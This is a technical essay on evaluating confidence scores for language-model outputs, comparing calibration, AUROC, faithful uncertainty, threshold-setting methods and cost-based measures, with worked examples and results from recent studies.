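Suppose two perfectly calibrated scores for 10,000 outputs, of which 2,500 are wrong, both have an AUROC of 0.71. The first score places 2,000 errors and 2,850 correct outputs in its higher-risk group, so a safety function can catch 80% of the errors by rejecting 38% of the correct outputs. The second assigns an error probability of 1 to 1,050 errors and the same lower probability to all other outputs. To catch 2,000 errors with this score, the safety function would have to reject tied outputs at random, including, on average, 66% of the correct ones.

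These are the two extremes. A calibrated score has a concave ROC curve, so the area under it is at least the area under two straight lines meeting at the point $(f, 0.8)$. The loss is therefore at least $f = 1.8-2\times\mathrm{AUROC}$. Because the curve is concave, it also can't rise above a straight line that touches it at that point, which gives a maximum loss. The table compares these limits with the reported losses, and with what the losses would be if the signals for errors and correct outputs had normal distributions with equal spread.

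| AUROC | Loss reported by Yona and colleagues | Loss with normal signals | Smallest possible loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 52% | 38% | 66% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 27% | 10% | 38% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 7% | 0% | 13% |

The reported losses of correct answers are typical of smooth, overlapping distributions, but an AUROC of 0.95 is not a general boundary. Some scores could keep the loss below 5% with an AUROC just above 0.875, while others would need 0.98. The main argument still holds, because no calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 can reach the target without losing at least 38% of the correct answers.

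Yona and colleagues report that models' published AUROCs on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. One study they cite found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, using a method that measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Another found a maximum of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and a third found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. These models are old, so the range is weak evidence about current ones, and it doesn't hold for every task. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96 for models that choose from a list of options, which is easier than recalling rare facts.

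Yona and colleagues also plot the results of leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of the models rarely decline to answer and make many errors, and those that make fewer errors decline more often. No model both answers most questions correctly and is almost always right when it answers. Yona and colleagues see this as a sign of poor discrimination. But a model would have to know most of the answers to do both, so the result also reflects limited knowledge. Developers also partly choose how often their models decline.

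### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues doubt that models can separate errors from truths well enough, so they propose that a model's wording should instead match its own uncertainty. They call this goal faithful uncertainty, and they redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error.

To measure it, an evaluator first asks the model the same question many times. The model's intrinsic confidence in an answer is the share of the repeated answers that don't contradict it. A second language model then reads the original response and estimates, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would be to think the answer true. This is the response's decisiveness. For a response with a set of assertions $A(R)$,

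$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{|A(R)|}\sum_{A\in A(R)}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}(A)-\text{confidence}(A)\bigr|.$$

If a model answers "1961" in six of ten attempts, "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" would be more faithful than "It was 1961".

Calibration and discrimination both compare a score with the facts, whereas faithfulness compares the confidence a model expresses in an answer with its other answers to the same question. A model that firmly states the same wrong date ten times out of ten is therefore perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will remove them. Faithfulness is judged answer by answer, so a model can't achieve it by hedging every answer equally, though it could achieve calibration that way.

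Evaluators average faithfulness evenly over confidence levels, so a model that is nearly always confident can't score well just by always sounding confident. Wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5 on this measure, and Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They think faithfulness is easier to improve than discrimination, because the model already contains everything it needs to match its words to its confidence.

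The benefit of hedging depends on who receives the answer. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 of them are right. Withholding them all would avoid 40 errors but lose 60 correct answers, while hedging them all gives the user 100 tentative answers to check. This helps a person who has time to check them, but does little for an automatic safety function, which must still accept or reject each answer. Wording that matches the model's confidence exactly ranks the answers in the same order, so it has the same AUROC and adds no discrimination.

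One objection to the pessimism of Yona and colleagues is that models may contain a usable representation of truth which researchers have not yet learned to read. They reply that such a representation would have to work for the whole range of rare facts, and that existing methods for detecting truth inside models generalise poorly. Their second point is evidence about current methods, but the limit they propose remains a conjecture.

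### Why studies of reasoning models use AUROC

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares two confidence signals in three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The signals are the confidence a model states and the agreement among its repeated answers. The paper uses AUROC because ECE and the Brier score treat a signal as a probability, and neither signal has a dependable scale. Models often misstate their confidence, and agreement depends on how many answers the researcher collects. With only two answers, agreement must be either 0.5 or 1.

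AUROC can compare signals that have no common scale. On mathematics tasks, the confidence stated in a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.71. Taking two answers and averaging the two signals raised it to 0.84. In the humanities, the same combination reached only 0.75.

AUROC depends somewhat on the scale, because a coarse scale creates ties. On mathematics tasks, the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.71 with two answers to 0.79 with eight, and part of that rise may come from having more possible levels of agreement.

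*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) raises a similar concern, that the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer need not be the probability that the answer is correct. *EpiCaR* (2026) presents AUROC as useful because it doesn't change when a model's confidence is rescaled. Another benchmark, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), requires both calibration and discrimination and describes an "inherent tension" between a high AUROC and a low ECE. The two may well conflict among the methods it tests, but the mathematics doesn't require this, just as it doesn't require the supposed limit of 0.83.

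These are good reasons to use AUROC when choosing between signals that a developer will later recalibrate, but the system's users may still need meaningful probabilities.

### Choosing a threshold

An operator can't use AUROC alone to choose a threshold or to work out how many of the accepted answers will be wrong. In the simulation, catching 80% of the errors left about 12% of the accepted answers wrong. If the base rate of errors were 5% instead of 25%, the same point on the same ROC curve would leave 2% wrong. For this reason, Yona and colleagues advise against relying on AUROC. They also advise against relying on ECE, and recommend plotting the whole curve of correct answers kept against errors remaining.

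A defender of discrimination can reply that the operator doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because the operator can choose a threshold from a checked sample of outputs, as with score C. Brom examined this approach in typed decision models, which take a question and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer. The safety function accepts an answer if its confidence exceeds the threshold, and is meant to ensure that, say, 95% of accepted answers are correct.

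The obvious method is to use the lowest threshold that meets the target in the sample. This often fails on new data, because chance makes some thresholds look better than they are. A method called Learn then Test is stricter. If $n$ answers in the sample exceed a threshold and $c$ of them are correct, it computes the probability of seeing at least $c$ correct answers if the true accuracy were exactly the promised $\alpha$:

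$$p=\sum_{j=c}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

Learn then Test starts with the highest threshold that has enough answers to test and works down. It stops when the $p$-value exceeds a chosen limit, such as 5%, and uses the last threshold that passed. With 200 accepted answers and a target accuracy of 95%, requiring only that the observed accuracy reach the target would allow ten errors, while Learn then Test would allow four.

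Brom repeatedly drew samples to set the threshold in each of 190 evaluations. The obvious method failed to meet the guarantee in 147 of them, and Learn then Test failed in none. Neither method needs calibrated confidence scores, because both measure error rates on the sample.

The reply assumes that someone can tell which outputs are wrong and can check enough outputs. Even if none of the accepted answers is wrong, Learn then Test needs 59 accepted answers to guarantee 95% accuracy and 299 to guarantee 99%. The reply also assumes that the sample and the future outputs are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. When Brom set a threshold on English requests and applied it to 51 other language settings, the 95% guarantee held in only eight. A guarantee based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing mistakes.

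A threshold also can't make up for a poor ranking. With the scores in Yona and colleagues' simulation, any threshold that achieved 95% accuracy on the accepted answers would accept fewer than 3% of all correct answers.

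## The case for judging a score by the cost of its decisions

A safety function can mistakenly accept a wrong output (a missed error) or reject a correct one (a needless rejection). On a third view of what makes a score good, calibration and discrimination matter only to the extent that they reduce the cost of these mistakes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) calls this approach consequentialist and matches common performance measures to the decision problems implicit in them.

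### The cost of a threshold

Let a missed error cost $c_M$ and a needless rejection cost $c_R$. If the safety function rejects outputs with scores above $t$, its hit rate is $h(t)$ and its false alarm rate is $f(t)$. The average cost per output, or cost-weighted loss, is

$$C(t)=c_M\,\bar{y}\,\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)+c_R\,(1-\bar{y})\,f(t).$$

If an output has a probability $q$ of being wrong, accepting it costs $q\,c_M$ on average and rejecting it costs $(1-q)\,c_R$. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

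$$q>\theta,\qquad \theta=\frac{c_R}{c_R+c_M}.$$

An operator with a calibrated score can use $\theta$ as the threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) proves that no other threshold does better.

Suppose a missed error costs 19 times as much as a needless rejection, so $\theta = 1/20 = 0.05$. The table compares scores A, B and C at this threshold on the same 10,000 outputs, with the cost of a needless rejection set to 1. A is 0.10 for every output. B is 0.02 for one group of outputs and 0.42 for the other, and C is 0.001 and 0.04 for the same two groups.

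| Score | Rejected above 0.05 | Missed errors | Needless rejections | Cost | Cost of rejecting the top 20% instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | everything | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 17,000 |
| B | the upper group | 160 | 1,160 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| C | nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 19,000 | 4,200 |

In the last column, the safety function rejects the 2,000 outputs with the highest scores, whatever the stated probabilities. With A, it has to pick them at random, so on average it misses 800 errors and rejects 1,800 correct outputs.

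C goes from having the highest cost to the joint lowest, although its probabilities haven't changed. Miscalibration adds to the operator's cost only if the operator uses the stated probabilities to set the threshold. But the operator needs a sample of checked outputs to choose the threshold for C, as with the 5% limit on the error rate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* cites a 2022 result that picking the best threshold is equivalent to recalibrating the score.

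In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) describe the cost of miscalibration as regret, the amount a decision-maker would have saved by responding to each stated probability in the way that turned out best. With the 0.05 threshold, C's regret is 14,800, because accepting its lower group and rejecting its upper group would have cost 4,200 instead of 19,000. A and B have no regret. Foster and Hart prove that calibration is equivalent to having no regret whatever the costs are, provided they are bounded. This is a good argument for calibration when a developer supplies one score to many users with different costs. But calibration doesn't guarantee low costs, since A has no regret and still costs more than twice as much as B.

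ECE also limits the average regret. If each stated probability has its own bin, the average regret can't exceed the ECE multiplied by the sum of the two costs, $c_M+c_R$. When a group's stated probability $P_k$ is on the wrong side of $\theta$, acting on it costs an extra $(c_M+c_R)\,|\bar{y}_k-\theta|$ per output. This is at most $(c_M+c_R)\,|\bar{y}_k-P_k|$, because $\theta$ lies between $P_k$ and $\bar{y}_k$. For C, the limit is $0.0912\times20$ per output, or 18,240 in total. The limit is of little use when missed errors have a very high cost. If a needless rejection costs 1 and a missed error costs 999, an ECE of 0.01 allows a regret of 10 per output, but rejecting everything would cost less than 1 per output.

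### Proper scores as averages over costs

To compare scores at different cost ratios, we can scale the two costs so that they always add up to 2. A needless rejection then costs $2\theta$ and a missed error costs $2(1-\theta)$. If the operator rejects every output with a stated probability above $\theta$, the cost of a single decision is

$$S_\theta(p,y)=\begin{cases}2(1-\theta) & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } p<\theta,\\ 2\theta & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } p>\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

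leaving aside ties between $p$ and $\theta$. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this an elementary score. It is proper, but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of $\theta$ the stated probability falls.

Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mix of elementary scores:

$$S(p,y)=\int_0^1 S_\theta(p,y)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad w(\theta)\ge 0.$$

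(The weight can also sit on single values of $\theta$.) For the Brier score, $w(\theta)=1$ everywhere. A wrong output with stated probability $p$ incurs a cost whenever $\theta$ is above $p$, and a correct one whenever $\theta$ is below $p$, so

$$\int_p^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=(1-p)^2,\qquad \int_0^p 2\theta\,d\theta=p^2.$$

These are the squared errors in the Brier score, so the Brier score is the average cost to an operator who uses $\theta$ as the threshold, if $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

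*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to estimate the Brier score of a model whose probabilities are hidden. For each test question, the evaluator draws a random threshold and finds out only whether the model's probability exceeds it. With some language models, the evaluator can do this by adding a chosen bonus to the score of one of two possible answers and seeing which answer the model gives. The average cost of these random decisions is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. The random thresholds add noise with a variance of at most 1/(3n) for n questions. With 10,000 questions, this noise has a standard deviation of up to 0.006, enough to hide the difference between A and C.

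The logarithmic score weights each threshold in proportion to $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, so a threshold of 0.001 counts about 250 times as much as one of 0.5. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to the value judgement that small differences between small probabilities matter so much. That judgement may be right for a system whose rare errors are catastrophic.

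Weighting all thresholds equally, as the Brier score does, is also a value judgement. It puts half the weight on thresholds above 0.5, where a needless rejection costs more than a missed error. If a missed error costs between 9 and 99 times as much as a needless rejection, the relevant thresholds run from 0.01 to 0.10 and get only 9% of the weight. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, argue that the choice of score should reflect the thresholds on which people act. Their employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, issues a thunderstorm outlook for emergency services that changes category at about 10% and 30%. A city that cancels its fireworks when the chance of a storm exceeds 60% needs accuracy around 60% instead.

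### Murphy diagrams and net benefit

A Murphy diagram shows the mean elementary score at every threshold $\theta$ instead of averaging over thresholds. The area under a score's curve is its Brier score, and the height at $\theta=0.5$ is the share of accept-or-reject decisions that are wrong. The table gives five points on the curves for A, B and C.

| Cost of a missed error, in needless rejections | $\theta$ | A | B | C |
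|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| about 32 | 0.03 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.082 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

B's curve is never above the other two, so no operator who sets the threshold this way would do better with A or C. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the general rule that a forecast whose curve is lower throughout is better on every proper score and for every decision-maker, and that recalibrating a miscalibrated forecast lowers its curve. The curves for A and C cross. C does better when a missed error is between 24 and 49 times as bad as a needless rejection, and A does at least as well at all other ratios. When the two mistakes are equally bad, all three scores lead the operator to accept everything, so comparing their shares of wrong decisions could not distinguish them.

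Murphy curves for real forecasts cross as well. Among the solar-flare forecasts discussed earlier, MCSTAT has a lower curve than ASSA at thresholds up to about 0.30 but a higher one above 0.50. NOAA's curve is lower than ASSA's throughout. Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared forecasts of a stronger class of flare, which occurred on 3.5% of 431 days. One of those forecasts used only the probabilities 0 and 1. It had the best Brier score by far but an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score. Its Murphy curve was the lowest at most thresholds, though not at very high ones.

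Doctors often express the same comparison as net benefit. As Steyerberg and colleagues explain, the threshold $p_t$ at which a doctor would treat a patient implies how the doctor weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed case. The threshold is low for a course of antibiotics and high for extensive surgery. If TP is the number of correct decisions to treat and FP the number of unnecessary ones, then

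$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac{\mathrm{TP}-w\,\mathrm{FP}}{N},\qquad w=\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

With a 10% threshold, an unnecessary treatment counts as one ninth of a correct one.

For a safety function, TP is the number of errors caught and FP is the number of needless rejections. At a threshold of 0.05, $w$ is 1/19, and the net benefit is 0.053 for A, 0.078 for B and 0 for C. B is therefore as useful as a function that catches 779 of the 1,000 errors with no needless rejections. Net benefit equals the base rate minus $C(t)/c_M$, so at a given threshold it ranks scores the same way as cost. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* reports a 2017 argument that decision curves are more relevant to clinics than the Brier score because they can leave out thresholds nobody would use.

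### How the operator chooses the threshold

Murphy diagrams assume that the operator takes the stated probabilities at face value. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues considered other decision rules. They let $\theta$ vary uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that the expected loss under each rule corresponds to a familiar performance measure. They illustrated the results with two classifiers, a naive Bayes model with an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree with an AUROC of 0.67.

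| How the operator sets the threshold | Measure that determines the expected loss | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | Share of wrong decisions | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to $\theta$ | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that a share $\theta$ of outputs is accepted | AUROC | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best value for each $\theta$ | Refinement, on the concave ROC curve | 0.095 | 0.209 |

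Which model is better depends on how the operator will set the threshold. The decision tree is better if the operator relies on the stated probabilities, and the naive Bayes model is better if the operator uses only the ranking.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider the last row optimistic because it assumes that the best threshold on the validation data will also be the best on new data.

Their paper also covers an operator who knows nothing about the costs. If this operator picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the mean absolute error. If the operator instead rejects a random share of the outputs, the expected loss again depends on AUROC.

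For the rule in the third row, the expected loss is

$$\frac13+\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})\,(1-2\,\mathrm{AUROC}).$$

A higher AUROC always lowers this expected loss, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues regard as a vindication of the measure. But when errors are rare, the rule works poorly and a sensible operator would not use it. In the running example, an operator who followed it at the 19-to-1 cost ratio would accept 5% of the outputs and reject the rest. B's expected loss would be 0.269, compared with 0.064 if the operator used its stated probabilities. Even a score with an AUROC of 1 would have an expected loss of 0.243, which is more than the 0.090 for the constant score A when the threshold equals $\theta$.

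They recommend the Brier score if the probabilities are reliable. If the probabilities are unreliable, they recommend the refinement when the operator has a reliable ROC curve for choosing thresholds, and AUROC when the operator does not.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised a more basic objection to AUROC. He assumed that an operator will use the best threshold for each cost ratio. AUROC then corresponds to an average loss over cost ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) compares this to choosing a measuring instrument according to the object being measured.

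The weights are easy to see for a calibrated score. Suppose we draw $\theta$ at random from the score's own stated probabilities, and write $\bar{S}_\theta$ for the mean elementary score at $\theta$. Then

$$E_{\theta\sim p}\bigl[\bar{S}_\theta\bigr]=4\,\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC}).$$

A states only 0.10, so its AUROC of 0.5 reflects its loss only when a missed error costs nine times as much as a needless rejection. B's AUROC of 0.856 reflects its loss at two cost ratios, 49 and about 1.4. The first has a weight of 80%, the share of outputs in B's lower group, and the second has a weight of 20%. Comparing the two AUROCs therefore compares A's loss under one set of costs with B's loss under another. But the costs depend on how the outputs are used, not on which score the operator buys.

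Hand's alternative, the H measure, keeps the optimal thresholds but uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. He recommended that researchers report it twice, once with a distribution that reflects their own beliefs about the costs and once with a standard one. His original standard, Beta(2,2), peaks at $\theta=0.5$ and has less than 3% of its weight below 0.10, so it gives almost no weight to the costs of an operator for whom missed errors are much worse than needless rejections. The 2012 paper proposes a new standard that shifts with the class sizes. At a base rate of 10%, it peaks at $\theta=0.10$ and has about 15% of its weight below that point.

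In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied that AUROC does not need weights that depend on the classifier. They assume that the operator rejects a random share of the outputs, whatever the costs. Then the expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every classifier. Hand accepts that people sometimes choose thresholds without regard to cost.

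The reply shows that AUROC can be interpreted coherently as an expected loss if the share of outputs to reject is chosen at random. An operator who knows the costs has no reason to choose the share that way, so Hand's objection still applies to that operator.

*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the H measure's assumptions about costs arbitrary and reports that defenders of ROC analysis consider them unnatural. It also says that AUROC is of limited value for evaluating classifiers. A researcher can avoid the dispute by using AUROC only as the probability that an error outranks a correct output, which means the same thing for every classifier but isn't a cost.

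### When ROC curves cross

If one score's ROC curve is above another's throughout, the first score has a higher hit rate at every false alarm rate. An operator who chooses the threshold from the curve then does at least as well with that score, whatever the costs of misses and false alarms. If the curves cross, the better score depends on those costs, and the area under each curve doesn't show at what costs the preference changes.

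For example, scores B and D from the section on AUROC are both calibrated, and B has the higher AUROC. But D, which assigns probability 1 to 400 errors and 0.0625 to everything else, has the higher ROC curve at false alarm rates below about 7%.

| Cost of a missed error, in needless rejections | Cost with B | Cost with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,480 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1,960 | 3,000 |
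| 19 | 4,200 | 9,000 |

Decisions based on D have a lower total cost than those based on B if a missed error costs less than about 2.6 times as much as a needless rejection. Above that ratio, decisions based on B have the lower total cost, until the ratio reaches 49. At that point both scores lead the operator to reject everything, so their costs are equal.

D has the better Brier score (0.056 against 0.064) because so much of the score's weight is on thresholds at which D does well. But an operator with a 19-to-1 cost ratio who chose D for its Brier score would incur more than twice the cost of using B. AUROC ranks B above D, which happens to be right for this operator but would be wrong for one with equal costs.

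Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as many times as their Murphy curves. The ROC curves of B and D cross once, and so do their Murphy curves. The Murphy diagram is more convenient here because it shows the crossing as a value of $\theta$, 0.275, which translates directly into a cost ratio. In the same paper, they prove that if one calibrated forecast is sharper than another, meaning roughly that its probabilities are closer to 0 and 1, it is better on both plots. Neither B nor D is sharper in this sense, because D is certain about a few errors but B gives a lower probability to most of the correct outputs.

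### Unknown or disputed costs

This view is hard to apply to safety decisions because the harm done by each kind of error is often unknown. Doctors have the same problem. Steyerberg and colleagues note that there may be too little data on harms and benefits to set a threshold, and that patients weigh them differently. With an AI system, the developer may bear the burden of needless rejections while somebody else suffers from the missed errors, so the two may never agree on how much worse one error is than the other.

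The usual reply is to plot the loss for every threshold and see whether the disagreement matters. The disagreement doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because B is never worse. The choice between B and D depends only on whether a missed error is more or less than 2.6 times as bad as a needless rejection, so someone who puts the ratio at 10 and someone who puts it at 50 can still agree on B.

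If the curves cross inside the disputed range, the evaluator can average the loss over that range alone. This average is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. With equal weight on every threshold from 0.01 to 0.10, the average loss is 0.042 for B, 0.084 for D, 0.099 for A and 0.136 for C. B ranks ahead of D, the reverse of their order on the Brier score. The evaluator still has to choose the range, but can state that choice openly, whereas it is implicit in the Brier score and AUROC.

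Even when the loss is plotted at every threshold, a few missed errors dominate the estimate at very small values of $\theta$. If each one counts as much as 999 needless rejections, missing six errors in 10,000 outputs instead of three adds the equivalent of about 3,000 needless rejections to a system's estimated loss, though chance could easily explain the three extra misses.

The plots also assume that all missed errors cost the same, a simplification that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make explicit. But a wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a wrong opening time. If a missed error costs 99 times as much as a needless rejection for one request and 4 times as much for another, the right thresholds are 0.01 and 0.20. Rejecting the top 20% by rank no longer works, because the operator should sometimes reject one output and accept another with a higher score. With calibrated probabilities,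 the operator can compare each output's probability with the threshold for that request, but C's probabilities would have to be recalibrated first.

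## Whether well-calibrated systems also discriminate well in measurements

Recent measurements on language models don't support inferring discrimination from calibration, or the reverse. The two are logically separate, so a developer could measure one and infer the other only if they rose and fell together in real systems. In the largest comparison, a model's rank on ECE barely predicted its rank on AUROC.

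Many studies can't help settle the question because they concentrate on one property. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) objects that researchers have mostly used AUROC alone to judge methods that measure how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use a confidence score to decide whether a model should judge a claim from memory or search for evidence. This requires a score that picks out likely errors, but their main evidence for the score is its calibration, measured by ECE. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, for example, the score's ECE was 0.129, compared with 0.235 for the model's stated confidence. The stated confidences were too high, so simply lowering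 them all could also have reduced the ECE, without ranking the claims any better.

A lower ECE means better calibration and a higher AUROC means better discrimination, so the two measures would be negatively correlated if well-calibrated systems also tended to discriminate well.

### Comparisons across models

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law. They took three confidence signals from each response: the average probability the model gave to its words, the confidence it stated as a number, and the certainty that a second language model inferred from hedging words such as "probably". They ranked the models by ECE and by AUROC, then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is zero when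 two rankings are unrelated. The correlations were generally low, and close to zero for the hedging signal.

With 80 unrelated models, chance would rarely produce a Kendall correlation beyond about ±0.15, so the sample should reveal any strong link. However, many of the models are closely related, which makes the effective sample smaller.

Calibration and discrimination often improved together within the Qwen3 family. Among the Qwen3 models compared, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger ones generally had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC, although the gains levelled off. (Guo and colleagues had found that larger conventional neural networks tended to be more overconfident.) Training the models to follow instructions also improved both measures, as did letting them reason before they answered. Across all the models tested, reasoning was associated with a marked improvement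 in calibration but only a modest one in discrimination.

These results are compatible with a correlation near zero across all 80 models. Model families differ in their training and in how they express confidence, and those differences can affect calibration much more than discrimination, or the reverse. A developer who makes a model larger might therefore see both measures improve, but could not infer from a competitor's lower ECE that the competitor's model has a higher AUROC.

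The hedging signal also had a high AUROC in small models, because they often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of doubt. The second model tended to treat such responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong. As Tao and colleagues point out, the small models had not become better at judging their own answers. This effect may help explain why the correlation was weakest for hedging, since it raised the AUROC of models that were otherwise poor at expressing uncertainty. A safety function could still use the signal, though a simple check of the response format might catch many of the same errors.

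Li and colleagues found a similarly weak relation among nine small open models. For the main version of their confidence score, the correlation between ECE and AUROC averaged −0.147 over three sets of reasoning problems. With only nine models, a correlation of that size has a 95% interval from about −0.74 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with no link or with a fairly strong one in either direction.

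### Different scores for the same outputs

Two models differ in their answers, accuracy and wording as well as in their confidence, so it is cleaner to compare several confidence signals for one model's answers.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that answer questions about future events. It used two signals. The first was the probability that the model stated for its answer. The second came from a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained the probes on answers whose correctness they knew and left the language models unchanged.

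| Model | Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Stated probability | 0.758 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Probe | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Stated probability | 0.669 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Probe | 0.768 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Stated probability | 0.691 | 0.255 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Probe | 0.783 | 0.102 |

For the Eternis model, the probe halved the ECE and left the AUROC almost unchanged. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but much too high above it. For instance, answers with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time. Such overconfidence can be severe without changing how the probabilities rank the answers.

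The probes improved both calibration and discrimination for the two GLM models. The improvement in discrimination is less certain than it appears in the table, because some of the reasoning traces available to the probe already contained the answer or a probability. After the researchers removed those cases, the AUROC gain was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that included zero, and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with an interval that excluded zero.

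The best probe also depended on the measure. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a different type of probe from the one in the table had a higher AUROC (0.790). In the Eternis model, one type discriminated well but was persistently overconfident, while a second type discriminated equally well and was much better calibrated. Both types used the same internal activations, so the difference in calibration came from how each probe turned those activations into a probability.

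In a test on competition mathematics, with 580 answers from each model, discrimination improved while calibration worsened. Researchers trained one probe on Qwen3-8B and another on a version of the model trained further to improve both its reasoning and its stated confidence. The second probe had a better AUROC than the first (0.929 compared with 0.894) but a worse ECE (0.143 compared with 0.083). Of all the signals tested in the further-trained model, the probe had the best AUROC, while a recalibrated version of the stated confidence had the best ECE, 0.125. A developer would need to know what the score was for before choosing between these two signals.

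Li and colleagues' results on advanced mathematics show an even wider separation between calibration and discrimination. The probability of the entire response had an AUROC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.50. The agreement among five answers to the same question had almost the same AUROC, 0.795, but an ECE of only 0.158. The models' stated confidence did badly on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.574 and an ECE of 0.451.

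Across the ten signals for which the study gives both measures on those problems, the correlation between AUROC and ECE is −0.13, so better discrimination appears to go with better calibration. Leaving out just one signal, agreement among answers, changes the correlation to +0.25, and better discrimination then appears to go with worse calibration.

Li and colleagues found a clearer relation when they varied the settings of their own method, which control how much of the model's reasoning counts towards the confidence score. Settings with a higher AUROC tended to have a higher ECE, with a correlation of 0.489. They interpret this as a trade-off. It may be one for somebody tuning that method, but the result doesn't show that other methods would behave the same way.

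### Low calibration error with weak discrimination

The case that matters most for a safety function is a score that passes a calibration test but can hardly identify errors. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results close to this case. They trained a confidence score for the language model Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and applied it to three other datasets. They compared several ways of recalibrating the score, with settings tuned on validation data, and the table shows the results for isotonic regression. The AUROCs appear to be for the score before recalibration, but isotonic regression barely changes the order of the outputs.

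| Dataset | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.759 | 0.020 | 0.157 |
| StrategyQA | 0.751 | 0.038 | 0.111 |
| bAbI | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.197 |
| MuSiQue | 0.625 | 0.017 | 0.224 |

The dataset with the lowest ECE also has the lowest AUROC. On MuSiQue, about 40% of the answers seem to have been correct, judging from the performance of a random score. A constant forecast would then have a Brier score of about 0.241, so the recalibrated score improves on it by only 0.017. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives an improvement of about 0.036. The ECEs of 0.017 and 0.020 do not reflect that the score is about twice as informative on HotpotQA as on MuSiQue.

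Yu and colleagues also tested a recalibration method that uses a larger language model to assess each reasoning step. On HotpotQA, it reduced the Brier score from 0.157 to 0.049. The ECE was already only 0.020, so most of that reduction must have come from better resolution. Extra information about the answers can therefore improve both calibration and discrimination. But the same larger model also graded the final answers, so the recalibrated confidence may partly predict how that model grades answers rather than whether they are correct.

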